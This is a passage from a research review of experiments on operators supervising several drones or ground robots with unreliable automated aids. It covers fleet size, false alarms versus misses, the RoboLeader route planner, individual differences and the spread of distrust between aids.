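| Time to report on a command target | 28.8 s | 29.1 s | 21.9 s | 26.9 s | 21.2 s | 25.6 s |

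Adding a second drone did not measurably harm performance on the main job. Pilots who steered by hand were about as accurate with two drones as with one, and neither the speed nor the accuracy of their reports on command targets changed significantly. Wickens and colleagues conclude that pilots maintained their performance on the mission at the expense of other tasks. Pilots asked to see or hear their flight instructions again much more often with two drones (p < 0.01). The size of the increase is unclear because the table in the report seems to give the figures for one and two drones on different scales.

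The second drone most clearly hurt the search for camouflaged targets. Pilots found 13 to 17 percentage points fewer of them with two drones than with one, in all three conditions (p < 0.001). Most of the extra targets they missed had been on the screen. Pilots without an autopilot sometimes drifted off course and never had the target on the screen, but this explains little of the loss. With no aid, 73 percent of the targets came into view with one drone and 68 percent with two. Of the targets that came into view, pilots spotted 76 percent with one drone and 52 percent with two.

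The effect of a second drone on gauge monitoring depended on how pilots learned of a failure. Pilots who had to watch the gauges took about three or four seconds longer to notice a failure with two drones than with one. Those who heard an alarm took 3.6 seconds with one drone and 3.9 with two, a difference that could easily be chance. The pilots with the alarm found fewer targets on average than pilots without any aid, though this difference could also be chance.

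The evidence that pilots responded more slowly without an aid is weaker than reported. Wickens and colleagues report p < 0.01, but their test statistic corresponds to a p of about 0.05. They also analysed every failure as a separate observation, although each pilot experienced several. A generally slow pilot therefore counts several times, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

In the team's previous experiment with one drone, pilots who were zoomed in on a target tended not to respond to the alarm. This time they responded nearly as well during an inspection as at other times. Wickens and colleagues credit the $10 and $5 prizes for the best two pilots in each group of six, and suggest that tunnelling into one task is partly a choice. That may be right, but the experiment had no group without prizes for comparison.

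### Switching between two screens

Sometimes both drones needed attention at once, for instance when a gauge failed on one screen while the pilot was inspecting a target on the other. Wickens and colleagues compared the time pilots took to do both tasks with the sum of the times the same tasks took on their own. Without aids, pilots generally took longer than the sum, and they seem to have lost time switching back and forth between the screens. The extra time was smaller with sound (p < 0.01) and with the autopilot (p < 0.001).

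When a failure overlapped with a target inspection on the other screen, pilots with the audible alarm finished both tasks in less than the combined time the tasks took separately, so they were doing part of the work in parallel. These overlaps were too rare for a statistical test.

The time it takes to switch between drones changes the estimate at the start of this section. If each check takes longer with more drones, because the operator has to find the right screen and then return to the interrupted work, the total time spent checking grows faster than the fleet. For example, if a check took 45 seconds with one drone but 60 seconds with four, the four-drone operator would spend 22 minutes an hour on alerts instead of 16.

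Wickens and colleagues also found that pilots finished the first task sooner when the second one arrived soon after it (a correlation of 0.68 between the delay and the time taken on the first task). They interpret this as extra effort under pressure. But the analysis seems to include only pairs of tasks that overlapped, and two tasks can overlap only if the first lasts longer than the delay before the second. Long delays would then appear in the data only with long first tasks, which alone would produce a positive correlation even if nobody hurried.

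Wickens and colleagues tested a very simple model of how the demands of several jobs add up. They scored each job by how demanding it was and summed the scores of all the jobs under way in each of the six combinations of aid and number of drones. The totals correlated at 0.93 with the share of targets that pilots found, but at only 0.49 with the share of failures they detected and 0.18 with the time they took to detect them. One would expect the weaker correlations, because the model ignores the difference between hearing an alarm and watching a gauge. Each correlation rests on only six points, which is very few.

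The experiment gives a rough idea of whether aids help more when pilots supervise more drones. The autopilot raised the share of targets found by 35 percentage points with one drone and by 39 points with two. Wickens and colleagues had reasoned that the second drone would double the benefit if pilots could only ever do one thing at a time, and it clearly didn't. The alarm and spoken instructions raised the share of failures detected by 7 points with one drone and by 25 points with two, but with 12 pilots in each group, the difference between the two gains could be chance (p = 0.21).

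### Three, five and up to twenty drones

Other researchers have gone past two drones, mostly without varying how often the aids were wrong. Their results differ on when an extra vehicle starts to do harm. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre had 24 people from the U.S. Air Force Academy monitor three and then five simulated drones, and found a significant disadvantage with five. They mention an earlier experiment by Draper and colleagues (2003) that found no significant difference between two drones and four. Warfield and colleagues (2007) had people watch one, two or four videos from very small drones with no aid, and the number of targets they detected did not change significantly. However, that count does not measure speed, false reports or effort.

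Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012), in *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review*, reviewed 53 publications for the Canadian defence department and found the same inconsistency. More vehicles generally raised the operator's workload and reduced awareness of the situation, but the effect on performance varied from study to study. One reason may be that the studies measured different tasks. The pilots in the two-drone experiment kept up the mission but let their target search get worse, so a researcher who had measured only the mission would have found no decline in performance.

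The largest fleets appear in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), a study of military drone operators. It began with how operators then monitored the health of their aircraft. They compared 13 numbers for each drone with a paper checklist, and the screen showed the numbers for only one drone at a time. Five operators with four to seven years of experience each did this for five drones. They took five minutes per drone, so one round of the fleet would take 25 minutes. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The operators said they couldn't imagine adding a sixth drone.

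Porat and colleagues then put all the drones on the screen together and labeled each number as intact, warning or fault. Operators now spent two minutes on each drone and, on average, detected a fault within five seconds. When the fleet doubled to ten drones, neither time changed. The researchers later sorted the numbers into groups, such as engine and communication, and added drones one at a time up to 20. They concluded that an experienced operator can supervise up to 15 drones efficiently with moderate automation, but can control the missions and cameras of only three.

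The labels are a simple fault aid. They compare each reading with a fixed range for the current stage of the flight, so they are seldom wrong unless the sensor is. This probably helps explain why performance did not drop when operators went from five drones to ten. An alarm that stayed silent while the drones were working properly would add hardly any work per drone, while one with a 20 percent false-alarm rate would add several alerts an hour for each. The figure of 15 drones therefore applies to an aid much more reliable than those in the experiments on unreliable alarms.

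The same five people also took part in every condition, in the same order and at least a month apart, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Porat and colleagues ran the experiments to improve a design step by step, not to separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of the display.

### Fleets with imperfect aids

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had operators supervise one, two or four simulated drones in an experiment on attacking targets. A decision aid gave advice that was either always correct or correct 95 percent of the time. Operators worked manually, under management by consent, or under management by exception, where they could only overrule the automation.

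Management by consent gave the best results overall. These operators destroyed the most targets per missile fired, and their drones took the least damage. They also had the best awareness of the situation, followed by the manual operators. Awareness fell as the number of drones rose at all three levels of automation, and it fell most for manual operators.

When the aid was perfect, operators who gave consent trusted it more as the number of drones increased. When it was 95 percent correct, both these operators and those who could only overrule it trusted it less as the number of drones increased. Operators who gave consent to the 95 percent correct aid also reported a higher workload than those who could only overrule it, because they double-checked its advice.

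This is the most direct evidence that an aid's errors matter more in a larger fleet, but the result has more than one explanation. If each drone requires the same number of decisions, an aid that is right 95 percent of the time makes four times as many errors an hour with four drones as with one, and people may respond to the number of errors they see rather than the error rate. They may also have trusted the aid less because they had less time to check its advice, which made each error feel more dangerous. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group four drones with a quarter as many decisions per drone, which would keep the number of errors per hour the same as with one drone.

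Trust ratings also don't show how much people used the aid. In a second experiment, Ruff and colleagues (2004) compared automation that needed the operator's consent with automation the operator could overrule. Participants supervised two or four drones, with aids that suggested new routes and identified targets. They hardly used the automation, though they used it somewhat more under time pressure. Consent no longer gave clearly better performance. Workload rose with time pressure when participants could overrule the automation, although the researchers had expected this kind of automation to reduce workload. An aid that people rarely use can do little good or harm, however reliable it is, so a study of fleet size also needs to record how often people follow the aid.

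Levinthal and Wickens compared operators of two drones with operators of four, all using an imperfect aid for detecting targets, in a 2005 Illinois report, *Supervising Two Versus Four UAVs With Imperfect Automation*, and a 2006 conference paper. Wickens and Colcombe cite the 2005 report as an example of research that varies the aid's alert threshold. The design therefore bears on whether a larger fleet makes one type of error worse than the other, which experiments with a single drone can't address.

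Both false alarms and misses should become more harmful as drones are added, so it isn't obvious how the comparison between them should change. False alarms take time, and an operator with four drones has less to spare. An operator who doesn't trust the aid to catch every fault has to watch the gauges or video for each drone, which is more work with four drones than with one. In the eye-tracking study of pilots with one drone, those with a miss-prone alarm spent 18.6 percent of their time looking at the gauges during quiet flight. At that rate, four sets of gauges would take 74 percent. Operators would almost certainly check each set less often and accept that they would miss some faults.

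### Does the crossover point move?

None of these results shows the crossover point moving with the number of vehicles. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper tested aids that were 95 and 100 percent correct, both far above every published estimate of the crossover. The aids in the two-drone experiment always worked, and Porat and colleagues improved their display without testing different levels of reliability. Other researchers varied reliability but kept the fleet the same size. For example, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* compared aids that were 60 and 90 percent reliable, always for a team of four ground robots. In 2012, six years after Levinthal and Wickens's conference paper, Bray-Miners and colleagues still listed the interaction between the number of vehicles and the reliability of the automation as a research gap.

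Adding drones could lower the crossover point by making unaided work worse, or raise it by producing more alerts. There are hints of both in the data. Pilots without aids did worse with two drones than with one, and the audible alarm seemed to help more with two, though that gain is uncertain. But trust in the 95 percent reliable aid fell as the number of drones increased.

Which effect is larger probably depends on how long a check takes. For the operator with four drones and the 81 percent reliable aid, false alarms take up about 43 seconds an hour if each check is a three-second glance, so even a slight improvement in fault detection would justify them. If each check means circling back and zooming in for two minutes, false alarms take up 29 minutes an hour. The same aid at the same reliability could therefore be well worth having for the gauges but worse than nothing for the target search.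 If the crossover point moves with the number of drones, it would also have to move with the time a check takes, so the results of an experiment that varied only the number of drones would apply to only one kind of task.

A proper test would need a group without an aid at every fleet size and several reliability levels on both sides of 70 percent. Testing one, two and four drones with no aid or with an aid that is 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable gives 15 combinations. At 12 pilots per combination, as in the two-drone experiment, the test would need 180 pilots if each flew in only one condition. Having each pilot fly with all three fleet sizes would cut the number to 60, but the pilots would then carry what they learned about the aid from one fleet size to the next.

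Even 180 might be too few. Rein and colleagues gave an interval 33 percentage points wide for a single crossover point. Detecting a shift of five or ten percentage points between one drone and four would require two estimates, each far more precise than that.

The experimenter would also have to decide whether adding drones should add events. In the two-drone experiment it did, because the second drone had its own gauges and targets. That is realistic, but any harm could then come from handling more events or from dividing attention among more screens. Keeping the total number of events the same would isolate the effect of divided attention, but each drone would then need attention less often, and the operator might find four drones no harder to supervise than one.

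## Teams of ground robots with an unreliable coordinator

To let one operator supervise more vehicles, a designer can have a single piece of software plan for the whole team and have the operator check the plans. This removes much of the work that each added vehicle brings, but errors can do more damage. A mistaken plan can divert several vehicles at once, whereas a false fault alarm sends the operator to one gauge on one drone.

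The U.S. Army Research Laboratory built RoboLeader, a coordinator for teams of ground robots. Researchers there then deliberately made RoboLeader unreliable to see how operators would cope. In a separate series of experiments, they gave unreliable target cues to people who played a tank gunner while also looking after a robot, and found that the more harmful type of error depended on the person.

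### How RoboLeader plans routes

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010), in *RoboLeader*, describe an early version in which each robot starts with a planned reconnaissance route through a town. RoboLeader plans new routes in three situations:

- An area turns out to be hostile or blocked. RoboLeader finds every robot whose route crosses the area and calculates a path tightly around it, so that each robot keeps as much of its original route as possible.
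- An area suddenly becomes important. RoboLeader selects the robots to divert, plans a path for each of them to the area, and then plans another from there to the robot's original destination.
- A robot breaks down. RoboLeader plans a route from the robot's position to its original destination, which the recovery forces can follow.

It searches for paths with a method based on A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes, and joins the new stretch to the old route. The operator then approves or changes the result, so this is a form of management by consent.

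Chen and colleagues had 30 participants either use RoboLeader to plan the robots' routes or plan them by hand. When the experimenters introduced no errors, RoboLeader shortened missions by about 13 percent but did not help operators find more targets. Operators found fewer targets and reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four. In a later test, the robots had to surround moving targets. Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011) report in *RoboLeader* that operators succeeded 63 percent of the time by hand and 89 percent of the time with RoboLeader's help.

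The Illinois autopilot did improve the target search, but it relieved pilots of constant steering. RoboLeader takes over only occasional route changes, so the operator still has the same number of videos to watch.

### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, introduced errors into RoboLeader's recommendations. Chen and Barnes published the work in *Human Factors* a year later, as *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. Each operator managed four ground robots, mainly finding targets and editing the robots' routes, while also monitoring gauges and handling communications. The researchers measured how well operators kept track of the situation.

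A route planner gives a false alarm when it suggests changing a route that needs no change, and it misses when it suggests nothing although a robot needs a new route. Some operators had a RoboLeader prone to false alarms and others had one prone to misses, with a reliability of 60 or 90 percent. Some scenes included friendly soldiers, which gave the operator more figures to sort through to find the targets.

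An example shows how much the two settings interact. Suppose RoboLeader has 20 chances to suggest a new route, the robots need one on 10 of them, and each version makes only one type of error.

| RoboLeader | Needed changes suggested | Needed changes missed | Unneeded changes suggested | Total suggestions | Suggestions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, false-alarm-prone | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
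| 60%, miss-prone | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 90%, false-alarm-prone | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 83% |
| 90%, miss-prone | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 100% |

At 90 percent reliability, the operator gets 12 suggestions or 8, depending on the type of error, and the work is much the same either way. At 60 percent, one operator has to judge 18 suggestions, while the other gets two and does nearly all the planning alone. Error type should therefore matter much more at the lower reliability. Averaging results over both levels would understate how much the operator's work differs between the two 60 percent versions.

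In the experiment, the type of error affected target detection, route editing and situation awareness, which Chen and colleagues describe as the tasks that involve visual scanning. Visual density, meaning whether friendly soldiers were present, also had a consistent effect on several measures. The researchers' abstracts do not rank the two error types on each task. They also mention no effect of reliability, which suggests that error type mattered more. But an abstract can leave out a smaller effect, so this doesn't establish that 60 percent reliability was as good as 90 percent.

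All three affected tasks compete for the operator's visual attention. With a miss-prone coordinator, the operator has to check the map for newly blocked routes, which leaves less time for the robots' videos. The operator could then find fewer targets but know more about where the robots are and what threatens them. With a false-alarm-prone coordinator, the operator has to look at the map whenever a suggestion arrives, which may interrupt the examination of a possible target. The same type of error could thus help one task and harm another, in which case neither type would be worse overall.

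Accepting a bad suggestion also has different consequences from believing a false alarm. An operator who believes a false target alert may waste a minute looking at a hay bale. An operator who approves an unnecessary detour lengthens the robot's journey and may leave part of the original route unsearched. If the false report is of an urgent area, RoboLeader may divert several robots, and the operator must edit several routes to undo the mistake. A missed route change delays the robot if the street ahead is blocked, but the operator may lose the robot if there is an ambush ahead.

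### Gunners who also look after a robot

The gunner experiments began because the Army planned a tank crew of a commander, a driver and a gunner, with nobody assigned to control the platoon's ground robot. In a computer model of the crew's workload, the gunner was overloaded least often, but sometimes stopped looking for threats in order to deal with the robot. Chen and Joyner (2006) tested this with people in a simulator, and participants found fewer targets around the tank when they also had to handle a robot.

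Chen and Terrence then gave gunners perfectly reliable cues to the direction of hostile targets. The cues improved target detection and the gunners' other work. But gunners with cues reported fewer of the civilians around the tank, whom the cues did not mark, probably because they looked at the gunnery screen only when cued.

Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, repeated the test with unreliable cues. Twenty-four students each completed three simulated drives of about 15 minutes. An icon on the screen showed the direction of a possible hostile target, and a belt with eight vibrating elements buzzed on the matching side of the waist. In each drive, the student had to fire on 10 hostile targets and report 10 civilians. A synthetic voice also asked a question every 33 seconds, such as which direction the enemy was from the robot.

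The student's work with the robot varied from drive to drive. In one drive, the student only watched the robot's video and called out targets. In another, the robot drove itself, but the student also had to examine still images and send reports. In the third, the student steered the robot with a joystick.

Twelve students had a false-alarm-prone aid with 10 hits, 8 false alarms, no misses and 2 correct rejections per drive. The other 12 had a miss-prone aid with 2 hits, no false alarms, 8 misses and 10 correct rejections. Both aids were right in 12 of 20 cases, or 60 percent. Dixon and colleagues used the same proportions in their gauge experiment, so any difference between the results must come from the tasks or the participants.

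The table gives the average percentage of each type of target that students found, and of questions that they answered correctly.

| | False-alarm-prone: watch | False-alarm-prone: manage | False-alarm-prone: steer | Miss-prone: watch | Miss-prone: manage | Miss-prone: steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets | 78 | 55 | 64 | 61 | 53 | 50 |
| Civilians | 33 | 44 | 32 | 58 | 47 | 41 |
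| Robot's targets | 91 | 64 | 77 | 91 | 74 | 64 |
| Spoken questions | 80 | 77 | 78 | 87 | 81 | 81 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid had a cue for every hostile target but still missed 22 to 45 percent of them. According to Chen and Terrence, anyone who followed every cue should have found more than 80 percent, as gunners with perfect cues did. Students with the miss-prone aid got only two cues per drive, so they must have found most of their targets without help. If they found both cued targets, they also found 38 to 51 percent of the other eight.

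The effect of error type on performance with the robot's targets depended on the difficulty of the robot task (p < 0.05 for the interaction). Error type made no difference when students only watched the video. Students did better with the miss-prone aid when they had to manage the robot, and better with the false-alarm-prone aid when they had to steer it. Only the steering result fits the prediction that misses do more harm to the concurrent task.

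The experiment had no group without cues, so it can't show whether either aid was worse than no aid. On the main job, students found an average of 66 percent of hostile targets over the three drives with the false-alarm-prone aid and 55 percent with the miss-prone one. That difference was small compared with the differences between people, since the standard deviation was between 16 and 30 percentage points in every condition.

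### Two groups with opposite results

Much of that variation was related to attentional control, the ability to concentrate and to switch between tasks. Students filled in a 21-item questionnaire on it before the drives. Its questions include how easily people return to a task after an interruption and whether they can hold two conversations at once. People who score high are better at resisting distraction in laboratory tests.

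Students with high scores did better with the miss-prone aid, while those with low scores did better with the false-alarm-prone aid. This pattern held for hostile targets and the robot's targets. For civilians, high scorers again did better with the miss-prone aid, but low scorers did about equally well with either. Answers to the spoken questions showed the same tendency, but it was not significant.

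Chen and Terrence explain the reversal by how much each group followed the cues. High scorers behaved as Meyer's account predicts. They did not comply with the false-alarm-prone aid, so they missed targets that it had pointed out. With the miss-prone aid, they did not assume that no cue meant no target, and searched for themselves. Low scorers followed the cues in both conditions, which worked well when the aid pointed to every target but badly when it missed eight out of ten. The low scorers also seemed to depend more on the miss-prone aid as the robot task got harder, while the high scorers did not, but the groups were too small to confirm this.

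Following every cue was a good strategy with this false-alarm-prone aid. It gave 18 cues in 15 minutes, and each told the gunner which of eight directions to look in. A gunner who turned the turret each time would see every hostile target but waste eight turns. Because the high scorers were good at dividing their attention, they may have ignored an aid worth following. If the cues had been harder to check, as the gauge alerts were for the students whom Dixon and colleagues tested, following them might have hurt the low scorers' performance much more.

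This doesn't explain why the high scorers did worse with false alarms than with misses. If they had ignored the cues and searched the scene themselves, they should have done equally well in both conditions. The false alarms seem to have made them pay less attention to the gunnery screen as a whole. They also reported fewer civilians with the false-alarm-prone aid, which supports this, since they could find civilians only by looking at the screen.

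The researchers expected trust to explain the difference between the groups. They suggest that low scorers trusted the aid more because they found it hard to do several tasks at once, and that high scorers preferred to rely on their own ability. But the two groups reported about the same trust in the aid in a questionnaire after the experiment. Low scorers may instead have followed the cues because they had no attention left to check them.

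The evidence for the reversal is suggestive but limited. The test statistics imply that the analysis divided the 24 students by error type, attentional control and spatial ability into eight groups, averaging three students each. The result for hostile targets is the strongest (p of about 0.015), and the result for the robot's targets is just significant (p of about 0.04). For civilians, Chen and Terrence report p < 0.05, but their test statistic corresponds to a p of about 0.08.

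Two other accounts come from the same line of work. Chen (2011), in *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment*, also concludes that attentional control significantly affected how people used unreliable automation. The book chapter *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* covers two gunner experiments, one with perfect cues and one with unreliable cues. Both publications probably describe the same experiments, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

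If the reversal is real, it could explain some of the disagreement about whether false alarms are worse than misses, which is what Chen and Terrence set out to test. Dixon and colleagues had eight people in each group. If half of all people are high scorers, a group of eight will split six to two or more unevenly about 29 percent of the time by chance, so two small groups can differ because of who is in them. The reversal would also mean that no single alert threshold suits every operator. Someone who follows cues readily would do better with a low threshold that rarely misses a target, and someone who tends to dismiss them would do better with a higher one.

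### Spatial ability, attention and video games

According to *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, attentional control mattered more for communication and gauge monitoring than for target detection and route editing when RoboLeader was unreliable. In the gunner study, by contrast, it had changed how people did the main job. Operators with four robots may put their main tasks first, as the Illinois pilots did when they got a second drone, so that their ability to divide attention mainly affects the less important tasks.

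Spatial ability is the most consistent predictor of performance across these studies. The researchers measured it with timed tests, such as deciding whether two drawings could show the same cube from different sides. People with high scores found more targets in the gunner study (p of about 0.02), the first RoboLeader experiment and the experiment with unreliable suggestions. In the last of these, they also edited routes better. *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) offers a likely explanation from earlier RoboLeader work. People with higher spatial ability scanned the robots' video views faster, which let them find more targets and keep better track of the situation.

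Gunners with high spatial ability scores tended to rely on the vibrating belt, and those with low scores on the icon (r = 0.51). The icon takes up some of the visual attention gunners need for finding targets, so those who were already worse at scanning may have chosen the cue that made scanning harder.

People who often play video games also did better. Wright and colleagues cite RoboLeader experiments by Chen and Barnes in which experienced gamers were better at finding targets and more aware of the situation. Chen and colleagues found similar advantages in the experiment with moving targets. The researchers didn't assign people to play games, so the experiments can't show that gaming produced the skill. People who already scan a screen quickly may be more likely to enjoy such games.

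Wright and colleagues also tested how much RoboLeader should do for people with different abilities. Thirty participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats around their own vehicle. They worked by hand, with a RoboLeader that kept the vehicles properly spaced, and with one that also suggested route changes.

More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload. People with low spatial ability did better with each increase in automation, but people with high spatial ability did worse with the highest level. People with high attentional control benefited from more automation, but people with low attentional control did not. This last result looks like the opposite of the gunner study's, where people with low attentional control seemed to depend most on the aid, but the two tasks differ. A gunner who feels a buzz on the left side of the waist can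 look left without further thought. An operator who gets a suggested route has to compare it with a map, and people who find it hard to switch between tasks may gain little from help they have to check.

In two later experiments, participants managed a similar convoy with a RoboLeader that sometimes suggested the wrong route. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that when operators had information about both the current and the suggested route, differences between people might affect the outcome more than whether RoboLeader explained its reasoning.

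Chen and Terrence mention personnel selection as one application of such findings. Spatial ability would be the safer criterion, since its advantage recurs across several experiments and tasks. Attentional control is self-rated, and its effect changes direction with the task and the aid. Selecting for high attentional control would have been counterproductive with the false-alarm-prone gunnery cues, which helped low scorers more.

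### Alarms that decide which robot comes next

RoboLeader tells the robots where to go. Software can also tell the operator which robot to attend to, and its errors then waste the operator's attention, which all the robots share. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, using a foraging task in which a team of robots searched an area. Robots sometimes failed, and the operator had to resolve the problem. In one condition, the software showed the operator one alarm at a time, with the shortest job first. In the other, it showed all current alarms in an open list. The alarm system was either 90 or 50 percent reliable.

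Performance was equivalent with the two displays. Operators with the more reliable alarms resolved a larger share of the robots' failures and turned to new problems sooner. Chien and colleagues also note that more frequent alerts contributed to better performance but increased workload. If the more reliable system was the one that issued more alerts, the 50 percent version must have erred mostly by failing to report problems, since extra false alarms would have made its alerts more frequent.

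The shortest job goes first because this minimises the average wait. Suppose three robots need help at the same moment, and their problems take 20, 40 and 90 seconds to fix, a total of 150 seconds in any order. If the operator works from shortest to longest, the robots wait 0, 20 and 60 seconds, an average of 27. If the operator works from longest to shortest, they wait 0, 90 and 130 seconds, an average of 73.

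A false alarm from a fourth robot, which takes 15 seconds to check, would usually go to the front of this queue because it is quick to deal with. The three robots that need help then each wait 15 seconds longer, which adds 45 seconds of waiting in total. If the software assumes that the alarm is real and will take 60 seconds to fix, it puts the alarm behind the two shorter jobs, and only the last robot waits longer. With an open list, an operator who suspects the alarm is false can leave it until the end, when it delays nobody, but has to read the whole list and decide.

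The damage grows quickly as the operator gets busier. If the operator takes alerts in the order they arrive, the earlier formula for the average wait also gives the extra delay that one more alert causes for all the others together:

extra delay for the others = (b × t) / (2 × (1 − b)²)

Again, t is the time per check, and b is the share of the hour already spent on checks. The table applies this to the earlier example of alerts per hour.

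| Vehicles | Share of the hour spent on checks | Operator's own time per false alarm | Extra delay for all other alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 45 s | 2 s |
| 4 | 27% | 45 s | 11 s |
| 10 | 68% | 45 s | 144 s |

With one vehicle, a false alarm does no real harm beyond taking the operator's time. With ten, it also delays other alerts by a total of 144 seconds in this example, more than three times as long as the check itself. Two-thirds of the alerts are false, and delaying a false alarm does no harm, so only about 48 seconds of the delay affects robots with real faults. That is still longer than the operator spends checking the false alarm.

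After a missed failure, the broken robot stands idle until the operator happens to notice it, possibly for many minutes, but it never joins the queue and so delays no other robot. In a small team whose operator has time to spare, a miss will usually do more harm than a false alarm, which favours a low alert threshold. As the queue lengthens, each false alarm does more harm, while a miss does more harm only if a busier operator takes longer to notice the broken robot.

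This may also explain why the two displays did equally well. The order of a queue matters only when several robots are waiting. If there was rarely more than one alarm at a time, the open list and the single alarm would have looked almost the same to the operator, whether or not the software chose well. In that case, the result would not confirm Chien and colleagues' conclusion that software can effectively direct the operator's attention.

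A busier test would also have to consider urgency, which the shortest-job rule ignores. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) point out in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that in a time-critical system, an operator who turns to high-priority tasks too late can make the whole system less effective, with potentially catastrophic results. A robot that is about to be captured might need 90 seconds of help, and the shortest-job rule would make it wait behind every quick check, including the false alarms.

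## Several aids of unequal reliability and the spread of distrust

Most experiments on unreliable aids give the operator a single aid, or several that err equally often. In real fleets, reliability probably varies more between aids. For example, one of four drones may have a dirty lens, so its target aid is often wrong while the aids on the other three are nearly always right. The operator should then check the bad aid often and the good ones rarely, which requires judging the reliability of each aid separately.

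An operator who judges each aid separately has what psychologists call component-specific trust. An operator with system-wide trust forms one opinion of all the aids and treats them alike. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated functions.

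### Two gauges, then four, then eight

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people do a tracking task that simulated a drone mission while they monitored two gauges. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. According to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, the aids were 100, 85 or 75 percent reliable, depending on the condition, and participants could agree with an aid or ignore it. Later authors usually cite the journal version, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), as Keller and Rice (2010).

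The two theories predict different rates of agreement. Suppose one aid is perfect, the other is 75 percent reliable, and people agree with an aid about as often as they think it is right. With component-specific trust, they would agree with the first aid nearly always and with the second about 75 percent of the time. With system-wide trust, they would agree with each about 87.5 percent of the time.

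Keller and Rice concluded that participants combined their experience of the two aids into one overall impression, and that the unreliable aid lowered their trust in the reliable one. Later authors call this contagion, or the pull-down effect.

Participants may have pooled the aids only because the tracking task left them too little attention to judge each one separately. The sample was also small, and the one bad aid made up half of the system. A 2010 study by Rice and Geels, which Rice and colleagues describe, had no tracking task and used four gauges, only one of which had an imperfect aid. That aid missed failures instead of giving false alarms. People still lowered their trust in the good aids.

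Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, describe what appears to be the same experiment, with aids that were either 70 or 100 percent reliable. Information about the aids and feedback on the results improved overall performance, but agreement rates still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

The next experiment, in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), had eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was 70 percent reliable and made either only false alarms or only misses, while the other seven were perfect. Both kinds of error affected how people used the perfect aids, and false alarms had a larger effect than misses on both compliance and reliance. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*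 (2013) is probably the journal report of the same work.

An operator may hesitate over a true alert from a perfect aid because the aid on the next gauge has often given false alarms. The operator may also keep checking gauges whose aids have never missed anything. This extends Dixon and colleagues' finding that an aid's false alarms damage both compliance with that aid and reliance on it.

The eight-gauge result doesn't fit the simplest version of system-wide trust, in which people average the aids. Both versions of the bad aid were 70 percent reliable, so the average was the same for both, and false alarms should have spread no further than misses. The average also moves very little when one aid in eight is bad:

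| Aids | Average reliability | Fall in the operator's opinion of the perfect aids, from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One at 75%, one perfect | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| One at 70%, three perfect | 92.5% | 7.5 points |
| One at 70%, seven perfect | 96.25% | 3.75 points |

An operator who averaged the aids' reliability would have little reason to treat seven perfect aids differently because of the eighth. But Tunstall and colleagues found an effect, so people may give the bad aid more weight than its share. The effect may also have been small and detected because the eight-gauge study had a larger sample, a difference Rice and colleagues note. An experiment that kept the same bad aid and varied only the number of good ones could distinguish the two explanations.

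Rice and colleagues also asked whether distrust spreads between largely unrelated devices. In an online survey, 94 people imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the fault. They then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. In a second survey, 120 people did the same for a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Rice and colleagues conclude that distrust spread from the failed device to the others in both cases. However, the significance tests they report include the failed device, so those tests alone can't show that trust in the other four fell.

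Of about a dozen personal characteristics, including age, income and experience with automation, only one predicted who lost more trust in the other devices: how negatively people said they felt when automation fails. It explained 21 percent of the variation in the first survey and 18 percent in the second. Respondents had no record of how the autopilot or brakes performed, so a passenger who sees the oxygen masks drop for no reason may sensibly wonder how well the airline maintains the rest of the aircraft.

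### Drones in place of gauges

Rice co-wrote all of these gauge experiments, so tests by other researchers are especially useful. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, replaced the gauges with four simulated drones. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a final report to the U.S. Air Force, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

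The drones flew to targets by themselves, and software labelled the vehicle in each photograph as enemy or friendly. The operator could accept the label without looking at the photograph or look at it for up to 2.5 seconds. The 161 students were split into four groups. In two groups, one drone's labels were right only 70 percent of the time and the other three drones' labels were always right. In the other two groups, all four drones' labels were always right. In each pair, one group received information about the drones' accuracy in advance and feedback after every response, and the other received neither.

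The two publications seem to disagree about the students who had this information. Walliser and colleagues report that when one drone was inaccurate, these students were less accurate, checked more photographs, spent longer on them and rated the perfect drones as less trustworthy. Shaw reports that the information helped students match their trust to each drone's reliability but didn't improve their performance much. Students without the information rated and checked all four drones about the same.

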